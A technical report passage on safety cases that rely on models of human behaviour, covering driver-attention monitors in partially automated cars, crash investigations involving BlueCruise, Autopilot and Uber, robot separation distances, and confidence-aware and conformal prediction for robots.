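Calinescu and colleagues give a good answer to some of these doubts in the 2021 paper, where they argue that DeepTake's accuracy is sufficient because the car can always keep itself safe, by stopping if necessary. On this view, a wrong prediction leads to an unnecessary alert or an avoidable stop, and the safety case rests mainly on the car's own ability to stop. The 2021 design could also slow the car when the driver's attention fell, which would give the driver more time, but the DeepDECS prototype has only the alerts.

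The argument works as long as the car detects every situation it can't handle. If it doesn't, as in the silent failures that Pakdamanian and colleagues built into their experiment, the car neither requests a takeover nor makes a controlled stop, and an attentive driver may be the only remaining protection. The argument also doesn't apply to level 2 cars, which the driver has to supervise at all times. Calinescu and colleagues hoped to extend the system to these cars later.

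How much evidence the prediction needs also depends on how it is used. Safe-SCAD uses it to add alerts, so a mistake usually leaves the driver no worse off than without the system. Pakdamanian and colleagues also propose letting drivers carry on with other tasks for as long as the network predicts a safe takeover. If the network wrongly classified a driver as attentive, that driver would then be allowed to keep reading, for example. This use needs much stronger evidence, from many more people and from real roads.

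Once cars with such a system are on the road, the manufacturer could compare the rate of lapses with the assumed 0.00225, but the car detects lapses only through the network. Suppose the network catches 90% of inattentive moments but also classifies 5% of attentive ones as inattentive. In the simplified model, it would report inattention at about 6% of checks, and more than four fifths of those reports would be false. If the chance of a lapse rose to 0.01, the network would report inattention at about 9% of checks. Data from a large fleet would show that increase clearly, but a similar increase could appear if the network had started to misclassify a new group of drivers. To distinguish the two causes, the manufacturer would need an independent measure of attention, such as people reviewing a random sample of cabin video.

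## Driver monitoring on public roads: when people adapt to the system

Many cars on public roads already monitor their drivers, using simpler methods than Safe-SCAD, which predicts how well a driver would take over. Monitoring matters most in cars with level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a study of nine large manufacturers, which found that 54% of the 2023 cars they made for the US market had automatic lane centring, a main component of level 2 systems. The safety argument for these cars assumes that the driver will notice whatever the automation misses. The monitor is supposed to keep that assumption true, but drivers learn how the monitor works.

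### How a car judges attention

The simplest monitors measure torque, the twisting force the driver's hands put on the steering wheel. *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use* (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023) describes the timer that UN Regulation No. 79 sets for assisted steering. The car must show a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, add a sound after 30 and switch the assistance off after 60. At 108 km/h, a car covers 1.8 km in that minute.

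Other cars use a camera to estimate where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on approved motorways, sorts the driver's gaze into zones and counts only gaze at the windscreen as attentive. If the driver looks elsewhere for five seconds, the car shows a visual alert, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a haptic alert, and finally brakes to 10 km/h or to a stop.

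In the 2022 version, any glance at the windscreen lasting at least 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second timer. A driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance back for 0.2 seconds, spending 96% of the time looking away without triggering an alert.

Every sign that these monitors use can be present when attention is not:

| Sign | How it can occur without attention |
|---|---|
| Torque on the wheel | The driver nudges the wheel with a knee or hangs a weight on it |
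| Touch | A hand rests on the wheel while the driver reads |
| Head pose | The eyes drop to a phone and the head stays still |
| Gaze towards the road | The driver is thinking about something else, or looking at a phone held in front of the windscreen |

A driver who sees a hazard may still not act because they expect the car to deal with it, and a camera cannot detect that expectation. The NTSB cites a 2018 experiment by Victor and colleagues in which drivers had this expectation even with their eyes on the threat and their hands on the wheel.

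### Tempe: an operator whom nobody checked

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had designed the system on the assumption that the employee in the driving seat would watch the road and intervene. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software left the response to the operator.

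The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator had spent much of the trip glancing at a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before impact.

A camera in the car recorded the operator, so Uber could easily have tested its assumption, but the NTSB found that the company rarely reviewed such recordings. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash, which removed the only other check on whether the operator was watching.

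### Autopilot: a recall, and an inquiry into the recall

Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system, so it is designed for constant supervision by the driver. In the crashes that the NTSB investigated between 2016 and 2019, the cars used steering torque to detect whether the driver was supervising. Before a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected torque for a total of 25 seconds. In a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver had been playing a game on a phone.

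The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened its own investigation and concluded that in some circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. In December 2023 Tesla filed a recall to update the software in every model with any version of Autopilot, conceding that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

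NHTSA then opened a second inquiry to assess whether the remedy worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update. When NHTSA tested updated cars with the camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began. According to Auto Dealer Today, drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could later reverse it.

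This evidence raises doubts about the remedy but doesn't settle whether it works. Twenty crashes mean little without the number of miles driven, and the other test shows only that the update didn't change when the warnings started if the camera was covered.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that by January 2026 Tesla had installed the remedy in 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or about 99%. Finding out whether drivers now supervise Autopilot better would require comparing their behaviour before and after the update. NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the regulator moved a separate investigation of that system, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, to the stage that typically precedes a recall.

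### BlueCruise: two crashes with eyes apparently on the road

In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit stationary cars at night on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The NTSB found no sign that either driver or either car had braked or steered before impact.

Ford's design depended on the driver in this situation. Ford had programmed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for a vehicle it had never detected moving, because road signs and bridges can look like stopped cars and cause needless braking. Ford also did not expect the separate emergency braking system to detect a stopped car with enough confidence to brake at such speeds in the dark. Both cars were travelling at over 70 mph, so the driver was in practice the only protection against a stopped car. The owner's manual warned drivers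 to watch the road but did not explain this limit.

The San Antonio driver was following navigation directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and after each look glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitor classed the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because each glance at the road restarted the timer.

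In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded the driver looking at the windscreen for five seconds. Its only photograph, taken two seconds before impact, shows the driver holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a stationary car with a phone. Whenever this person looked at the phone, the monitor recorded a gaze at the windscreen. The test used only one person, who was taller than the driver, so it shows that the monitor could make this mistake, but not that it did so on the night of the crash. The NTSB also blamed alcohol, which the monitor was not designed to detect, and a speed of 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone.

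Ford replied, in a CNN report carried by KTVZ, that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is true. The design passed verification because the timer worked as Ford had specified, but it failed validation because a glance of a fifth of a second counted as attention under that specification. The journalist David Shepardson reported that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy did not think Ford's updated version of BlueCruise would have prevented the crashes.

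Ford was also slow to learn that its assumption had failed. It found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a message the driver had posted on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash from an NTSB inquiry. The data Ford received from its cars did not include whether the airbags had gone off. US rules require manufacturers to report crashes involving level 2 systems, but only the ones they know about, so the number of reports cannot be used to compare Ford's system with Tesla's. Tesla's cars report crashes automatically, and between July 2021 and December 2025 the company filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the national total, while Ford filed 35.

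### What changes after the first weeks

The San Antonio driver had bought the car new, and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles. The NTSB ruled out unfamiliarity with the system as a factor in either crash. Trials with first-time users would therefore have missed drivers like these. Several field studies show how quickly people stop behaving like first-time users.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people instrumented cars for a month. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, studied 29 drivers of a Volvo with a level 2 system called Pilot Assist. They measured how much of the time on fast roads each group spent on distracting tasks such as handling a phone, using the car's screen or eating:

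| Group | Weeks 1–2, driving manually | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, driving manually | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. A two-week trial with these drivers would have suggested that the automation reduced distraction compared with manual driving, but the result reversed over the next two weeks.

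The individual percentages are uncertain, however. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the second fortnight and group A for about an hour. The increase in group A was not statistically significant. Group C was distracted from the start, but it differed from the other groups in that its members drove more, their training emphasised the benefits of the system, and their cars had newer software. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Reagan said the researchers could not say for sure whether the software explained the differences.

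Not every change appeared in both groups. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports an earlier analysis of group A, which found that after a month drivers were over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as when driving manually. Group B's drivers almost never took both hands off.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how people respond to the monitor itself. They lent Tesla Model 3s to 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used a system like Autopilot. At the time, Autopilot's monitor relied on steering torque. It first flashed a message, then added tones, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. In 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders.

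Between the first and fourth weeks, the number of reminders per mile that ended at the first stage rose by 26%, while the number that escalated fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the first message. They still took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel, but they took both hands off again about a second sooner once the reminder stopped. They also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things in the seconds around a first-stage reminder.

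The researchers analysed behaviour only around reminders, so the study doesn't show how attentive people were during the rest of the drive. But the change in the reminders fits a longer study by Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, in which warnings also increased over six to eight weeks, according to AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time*. However, drivers in that study also adapted sensibly by using the automation less in heavy traffic and bad weather.

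### Why a model of new users fails

Behavioural adaptation undermines a safety case in two ways. The first is that early data can underestimate the risk. If stopped cars appear at random moments, the chance that one appears while the driver is distracted equals the share of time the driver spends distracted. For group B, an estimate of this chance from the first two weeks would be 7.4%, less than a third of the figure for the next two weeks.

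Adaptation also changes what the monitor's signals mean. In the Tesla study, about one reminder in 22 escalated in the first week, compared with about one in 124 in the fourth. An engineer who measured inattention by escalated warnings would conclude that the drivers had improved greatly, while one who counted first-stage reminders would conclude that they had got worse. A nudge on the steering wheel may be fair evidence that a new user has looked up, but an experienced user may give the same nudge out of habit, without looking away from a phone. The sensor is then still accurate, but the model that links the nudge to attention is out of date.

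A longer trial would help, but after four weeks Mueller and colleagues could not tell whether behaviour had settled. They also could not separate the effects of getting used to Autopilot and getting used to an unfamiliar car. A manufacturer that wants to rely on experienced drivers' attention needs data from owners driving their own cars after months of use.

### What regulators and test bodies require

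In a 2023 report to the British government, Carsten and colleagues found that level 2 automation makes drivers less attentive and that hands-free versions make this worse. They also considered it "somewhat in doubt" whether current monitors could reliably detect inattention. UNECE was still discussing rules for newer level 2 systems at the time. Those discussions led to UN Regulation No. 171, which came into force in 2024. It requires the car to check that the driver's hands and eyes are engaged in driving, and to escalate its warnings if they are not.

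The European Union requires distraction warnings based on the driver's gaze in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The most specific published tests come from Euro NCAP, a European programme that gives new cars safety ratings. Its protocol for driver engagement is stricter than Ford's 2022 design on every point that mattered in the two crashes:

| | BlueCruise, 2022 | Euro NCAP |
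|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Counted, with a limit of 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Classed as looking at the road | The monitor must detect it |

The San Antonio crash can be used to check these limits. The NTSB estimated that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That seems slightly high, because it includes a long look away that mostly came before the 30 seconds began and set off an alert 29 seconds before the crash. Without the time before the 30 seconds, the total is about 10 to 13 seconds, which still reaches Euro NCAP's limit. However, one more warning might have made no difference, because the driver received another alert eight seconds before the crash and was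 looking at the screen again within three seconds.

A driver could also exploit Euro NCAP's rule by looking away four times for just under 2.5 seconds each, with quick glances at the road in between, and then watching the road for two seconds. Repeating this pattern indefinitely would let the driver look away almost 80% of the time. Few people would do this deliberately, but the Tesla drivers learned a timer within weeks without anyone teaching them.

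All of these tests apply to a new car. After sale, Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in use and report to the approval authorities, and UN Regulation No. 156 requires them to assess whether a software update affects an approved system. Reports of dangerous events can show that a monitor fails badly, but not how often it mistakes an inattentive driver for an attentive one. The United States has no performance standard for driver monitors, so manufacturers there don't have to demonstrate a set level of accuracy before sale or after an update. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require monitors that count accumulated short glances and can distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone.

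Each software update could change how drivers behave, and so make earlier measurements of their attention obsolete. Updates are frequent enough for this to matter. During the Volvo study, dealers installed two that nobody had asked for. After the first, the steering assistance stayed on in places where it had previously cut out, and the second changed the warnings. The dealers' paperwork gave few details. The cars in the Tesla study ran 12 versions of the software.

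### Nuisance, evasion and privacy

Drivers in the Tesla study already received a first-stage reminder about every three miles. In 52% of the cases that the researchers could assess, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel before the reminder, as Tesla required, but wasn't turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect. A camera avoids this kind of false alarm, whereas if the timers on such a sensor were shortened, drivers would mostly learn to silence the reminders.

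Drivers responded most clearly to lockouts, the strongest measure, which fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall may largely reflect that person's learning. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on within minutes. Mueller and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, making the system escalate faster for people who keep triggering reminders, which would spare most drivers the extra nuisance.

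Evasion is harder to prevent. Drivers ended 126 reminders by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. The IIHS now tests whether a weight on the wheel can defeat a system and whether the monitor detects a driver holding a phone-shaped object. An alternative is to give drivers less reason to stop paying attention. The NTSB cites research in which drivers stayed more engaged when the car shared the steering with them and, as a result, held the lane less precisely. This approach requires hands on the wheel, which is an argument against hands-free systems, however good their cameras are.

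Privacy protections limit how well anyone can check a driver monitor. Ford's monitor stored data only when an event such as a crash or sudden braking triggered it, and then kept six seconds of gaze readings and one photograph. Owners had to agree to share driving data before first using BlueCruise, but could later withdraw consent and keep the feature. These protections are reasonable for people who don't want their car to film them, but they leave the manufacturer with little evidence about what its monitor misses on ordinary trips. Manufacturers could get that evidence without recording everyone by paying some owners to provide the sampled cabin video that Safe-SCAD would need.

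A longer reset is the change with the strongest case. Attentive drivers routinely look at the road for two seconds at a time, so they would hardly notice it, and it would end the pattern of brief glances that BlueCruise accepted in San Antonio. Ever shorter alert times have a weaker case because they would interrupt more people who are driving safely.

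## Robots near people: fixed safety distances and predictions that check themselves

The basic safety rule for industrial robots requires the robot to stop before a worker can reach it, even if the worker suddenly starts walking straight at it. The rule assumes a maximum speed for the worker and nothing else, not even that the worker is paying attention. Most people near a robot never walk straight at it, so the robot often slows down or stops unnecessarily. Researchers have tried to recover the lost time with software that predicts where each person will go and checks the predictions against what the person does.

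### The separation formula

Engineers call the rule speed and separation monitoring. A laser scanner or camera measures the gap between the person and the robot, and the robot must slow down or stop before the gap falls below a protective separation distance. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* gives the formula. With its two terms for measurement error combined into one, it is

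*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*

*S*ₕ is how far the person can walk before the robot stops, *S*ᵣ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and *S*ₛ is how far it moves while braking. *C* allows for an arm that reaches past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor responds, and *Z* allows for errors in the measured positions.

Suppose a robot's hand is moving towards a worker at 1 metre per second. The sensors and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The standard walking speed is 1.6 metres per second.

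| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The worker walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| The robot moves before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The robot moves while braking | 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 | 0.15 |
| Reach past the sensor's edge | Assumed | 0.20 |
| Measurement error | Assumed | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.19 |

At half the speed and with the same braking force, the robot stops in 0.15 seconds and the total falls to 0.79 metres. A robot can therefore work closer to people if it moves more slowly.

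The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO (2025) published a new edition of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot applications, in February of that year. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the two and found that the new edition incorporates the specification, turning recommended methods into requirements.

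The walking speed comes from ISO 13855, another standard, which covers where to place light curtains, pressure mats and similar safeguards. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a web page from a maker of safety equipment, gives the 2024 edition's formula as *S* = *K* × *T* + *D* + *Z*. *K* is 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2 for a reaching hand, and *T* is the time from detection until the machine is safe. *D* is how far a body part can get past the safeguard before it responds, and *Z* covers other margins, such as brakes that weaken with age. If the machine can move towards the person, engineers add the distance it covers while reacting and braking. In the example, that distance is 25 centimetres, as in the table.

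Engineers who measure *T* use the longest of ten stops. The extra margins matter because the next stop could take longer than all ten. Under the same conditions, the chance of this is one in eleven, since each of the eleven stops is equally likely to be the longest.

### Running, falling and robots that can't simply stop

ISO (2024) describes the approach speeds in ISO 13855 as "time tested and proven in practical experience", but the standard does not cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies only to people aged 14 and over. If the worker in the example runs at 4 metres per second, the worker and the robot collide after about a quarter of a second, while the robot is still moving at half its original speed. This happens even if the whole 1.19 metres is available when the sensor responds. Anyone who uses the rule in a safety case has to argue separately that nobody will run or fall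 into the robot, for example because a fence blocks the way.

The rule also requires the robot's stopping time to be predictable. An arm bolted to the floor can brake and stay put, but a humanoid's stopping time depends on where it is in its stride and how its software keeps it balanced. The humanoid may also be walking towards the person. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore bases the distance on the worst stop measured and limits the robot's routes and speed, but it does not present the result as a certified separation.

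### What the distance costs

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, cite a survey of German firms that install robots, in which 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. They look for the best size of protective field, the area around a robot in which a person's presence makes it stop. A large field lets the robot move fast, but people who are only walking past keep stopping it. A small field causes fewer stops, but under the separation formula the robot has to move more slowly or brake harder.

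The researchers installed a camera at two robot cells in working factories and recorded where people walked over several shifts. For each possible field, their software calculates the highest robot speed the formula allows with a worker approaching at 1.6 metres per second. It then replays the recorded walks, counts how often the robot would have stopped, and adds up the time lost to stops and slower movement. In one cell, the proposed safety distance was 1.435 metres instead of 1.744. Productivity in the two cells rose by 9% on average. Two cells are too few to show what a typical factory would gain, and confidentiality agreements prevented full publication of the data.

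This use of a human model is easy to justify in a safety case. The software uses the camera data, which show where people tend to walk, only to choose among fields that all satisfy the formula. If people change their routes, the robot loses time but still stops before a walking worker reaches it. A safety engineer also reviews each proposal before it takes effect. Even so, Bajrami and colleagues could recruit only two companies. Firms worried about data protection, and the two that took part were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance tests.

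Controllers that adjust the robot's speed during the task can save more time. Bajrami and colleagues cite one that cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed version of the rule, though researchers usually test such controllers in simulation or in a laboratory.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, object to the assumption that people approach at a constant speed, which they say causes unnecessary stops. Their controller uses the person's acceleration to predict how small the gap would become if the robot began its slowest stop now, and permits only commands that keep that gap large enough. Suppose a worker is walking at 1.6 metres per second but slowing by 2 metres per second every second. In 0.4 seconds the worker covers 48 centimetres, instead of 64 at a constant speed, so the robot could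 come 16 centimetres closer. But if the worker speeds up again, the robot no longer has those 16 centimetres in which to stop, so the worker's safety depends on the prediction, as well as the robot's productivity.

### Measuring confidence in a prediction

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a way for a robot to estimate how well its predictions are working. It starts from a common model in which people tend to choose actions that serve their goals. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(*βQ*), where *Q* is the value of the action to the person and *β* is zero or greater. For someone walking to a known place, *Q* is minus the total distance they would walk by taking this step and then going straight there.

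Suppose the goal is 5 metres straight ahead and the person takes a one-metre step forward, left, right or back. The total distance is 5 metres after a step forward, 6.1 after a step to either side, and 7 after a step back. The model then gives these probabilities:

| *β* | Forward | Left | Right | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26% | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| 1 | 56% | 18% | 18% | 8% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Almost 0 |

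Researchers have traditionally called *β* the rationality coefficient. Fisac and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how well the robot's model currently fits the person. Someone who walks around spilled coffee is behaving sensibly, but the detour is very unlikely under a model that doesn't include the spill.

The robot estimates *β* by tracking the person. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only two candidate models and three possible moves: straight on, left or right. The accurate model, with a high *β*, gives straight on a probability of 0.9 and each turn 0.05. The vague model, with a low *β*, gives each move 0.33. The robot begins with a probability of 0.9 that the accurate model applies, and then the person turns left. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

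0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.33) = 0.045 / 0.078 ≈ 0.58

A second left turn reduces it to 0.17. Over the same two moves, the predicted chance that the next move is also a left turn rises from 8% to 28%. The region the person might soon occupy widens, and the robot plans a path that leaves more room.

A long run of ordinary behaviour could make the robot slow to detect a change. After 20 steps straight ahead, the person in this example would have to make 12 surprising turns before the accurate model's probability fell below one half. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues therefore move the probabilities slightly back towards equality, so that older evidence counts for less.

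### Sixteen people and a quadcopter

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter crossing the same room. The quadcopter rejected any point on its path where the calculated chance of a collision was above 1%. The researchers compared the adaptive method with two versions that kept *β* fixed, one at 10 (high confidence in the predictions) and one at 0.05 (low confidence).

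When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three versions did about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill that was not in the robot's model, the adaptive version kept further away from them than either fixed version and reached its destination sooner. When people walked to a goal the robot didn't know about, the distances were similar, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster. The researchers also flew a real quadcopter around a person.

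A recorded walk can't change in response to a robot, so these tests could not show what people do when a quadcopter comes near. The model also assumes that people ignore the quadcopter. A low *β* makes the prediction vaguer about direction but not about speed. The modelled person either stands still or walks at about 1 metre per second, a figure the software adjusts using a moving average. Even at the lowest *β*, the prediction therefore doesn't allow for someone who suddenly starts running. The industrial rule also leaves out running, but it covers a brisk walk in the worst direction.

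The 1% limit is also less strict than it sounds, because the software counts only the risk at a path's most dangerous moment. If a path has ten moments with a risk of 1% each, the true risk is between 1% and 10%, but the software uses 1%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic but argue that the robot keeps replanning as new observations arrive, so it rarely follows a risky path to the end.

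The early versions computed predictions slowly, so they had to move slowly and could handle at most two people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) runs the prediction on a graphics processor. The software simulates many possible futures for each person at once and updates them 125 times a second, about 300 times faster than an equivalent program on an ordinary processor. It estimates each person's goal together with *β*. Lu and colleagues demonstrated it on a real robot moving among several people with different destinations. In their worked example, the planner heavily penalises positions where the chance of a collision is at least 10%, a much looser limit than the quadcopter's.

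### When the other person makes room

A model in which people ignore the robot works badly for a car joining a roundabout, where another driver may slow down to let it in. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents a safety monitor for this kind of situation. The monitor lets the car's ordinary planner drive until the car reaches the edge of an unsafe set, then takes over and steers away. The unsafe set contains every situation in which the other driver could cause a collision whatever the automated car did. If the monitor assumes that the other driver may do anything physically possible, the set is so large that the monitor keeps interrupting harmless manoeuvres.

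Tian and colleagues shrink the unsafe set by excluding actions that are very unlikely under a game-theory model in which one driver leads and the other accommodates. The software estimates who is leading and the value of *β*. If the other driver's behaviour fits neither role, *β* falls, every physically possible action becomes plausible again, and the unsafe set returns to its full size.

They simulated three kinds of driver at a roundabout and ran each one 20 times. The figures show how often the monitor overrode the planner:

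| Other driver | Full-size unsafe set | Adaptive set |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Behaves roughly as modelled | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Ignores the automated car | 42.1 | 41.7 |

There were no collisions in these runs. When Tian and colleagues removed *β*, so that the monitor always relied on the model, in 25% of runs the car collided with the driver who ignored it. When they kept *β* and instead assumed that drivers never respond to the automated car, there were no collisions, but the monitor intervened about as often as with the full-size set, even though the other driver was making room.

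These results are good evidence that a robot should check its model, but weak evidence of how safe the robot is when it does, because twenty runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%. The researchers also replayed 200 recorded encounters between real drivers. The adaptive set flagged fewer of them as unsafe than the full-size set did, but recorded drivers cannot respond to a different manoeuvre by the automated car.

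### Conformal prediction

Estimating *β* shows only which of the robot's models fits best, and all of them may fit poorly. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that bounds a prediction's error using only a record of past errors.

Suppose a robot has predicted where each of 99 people would be one second later, and engineers have measured the error in each prediction and sorted the errors from smallest to largest. If the next person's error arises in the same way as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99. If that 95th error was 40 centimetres, a circle of that radius around the next prediction has a 95% chance of containing the person. This method works for any predictor, although a less accurate one needs a larger circle.

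The errors, including the newest, must be exchangeable, which means that they were equally likely to occur in any order. Ninety-nine readings from one worker in ten seconds would not meet this condition for a robot about to meet someone else. If each person counts once, the 16 people in the quadcopter study would not be enough for a 95% bound, because using the largest of 16 errors as the bound guarantees only 16/17, or 94%, coverage. The 95% is also an average over all the records that engineers might have collected. About one in 40 records of 99 errors would produce a circle that contains the next person less than 90% of the time.

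The robot's behaviour can make future errors differ from past ones. Suppose engineers collected the 99 errors while the robot kept well away from people, then used the 40-centimetre circle to let it pass closer. If one person in five now jumps aside by more than 40 centimetres and the rest walk as before, the circle fails 24% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) instead of 5%. Engineers could record new errors and draw a larger circle, but the robot would then take a different path, and people might respond differently again. People may also change their behaviour over weeks, as drivers did with partial automation.

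Adaptive versions of the method adjust the circle after every prediction. In one simple form with a 5% target, the radius grows by 9.5 centimetres after each miss and shrinks by 0.5 centimetres after each success. The radius stays level only if there is one miss for every 19 successes. If it starts between 0 and 2 metres and no error can exceed 2 metres, the share of misses after *n* predictions is at most

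0.05 + 2.1 / (0.1 × *n*)

This is because more frequent misses would push the radius past the largest possible error, after which there could be no more misses. After 2,100 predictions, or three and a half minutes at ten a second, at most 6% can be misses. This guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, so it holds even if people react to the robot.

However, it concerns only the overall share of misses and gives no probability for the next prediction. A 5% share amounts to three minutes of misses in an hour, and all three could occur while a worker is leaning into the robot's path. The radius also takes time to grow. If it is 40 centimetres when the errors suddenly jump to one metre, it takes seven misses to grow enough. At ten predictions a second, that is 0.7 seconds, in which a worker can walk 1.1 metres.

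*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from a conference programme, lists conformal prediction among the techniques robots could use to assess risk while operating. It also calls for robots to monitor whether their own assumptions still apply. A conformal bound makes this fairly easy, because the software can count how often the bound fails. If a 95% bound still held, 12 or more misses in 100 separate encounters would happen less than 1% of the time.

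### What a verified monitor proves

Whichever prediction a robot uses, some software has to turn it into a decision to continue, slow down or stop. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, wrote a runtime monitor for this job in Lean 4, a language in which the same code can run as a program and serve as the subject of machine-checked proofs. The monitor assigns one of four risk levels and picks an action:

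| Risk level | What leads to it | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | None of the conditions below | Continue |
| Warning | The person is within the warning distance, or the robot is too fast | Slow down |
| Danger | The person is within the stopping distance, or the contact force is too high | Protective stop |
| Emergency | An emergency signal | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved that, for every possible input, the robot continues at full speed only if the risk level is "safe", and that the monitor never picks a more severe action than its policy requires. The proofs rule out, for example, a programming error that lets a low contact force cancel a warning about distance. As a demonstration, Rashid ran the monitor on seven hand-written situations, but has not yet connected it to a robot or live sensors.

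The proofs take the monitor's inputs as given, but several of these are estimates about a person. Suppose the warning distance is 2 metres and a camera reports a worker at 2.1 metres who is really at 1.1. The monitor lets the robot continue at full speed, as its policy requires. The same happens if the camera misses the worker entirely. The theorems also hold for any choice of distances, even a stopping distance of one centimetre, and Rashid leaves the developers of each application to validate their choice.

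The inputs also include the robot's speed but not the worker's, so the result is the same whether a worker 2.1 metres away is standing still or running towards the robot. Developers have to choose distances that allow for the fastest approach they want to cover, so the argument still depends on an assumed human speed.

A conformal bound could help here. If the distance measurement has a 95% error bound of 40 centimetres, engineers could subtract 40 centimetres before passing the distance to the monitor. At least 95% of the time, the monitor would then act on a distance no greater than the true one. The proof adds no further uncertainty, but it can't remove the remaining 5%. The software's running time also matters. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that functional safety standards require engineers to calculate the separation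 distance from the software's worst-case running time and to take hardware faults into account.

### Finding out too late

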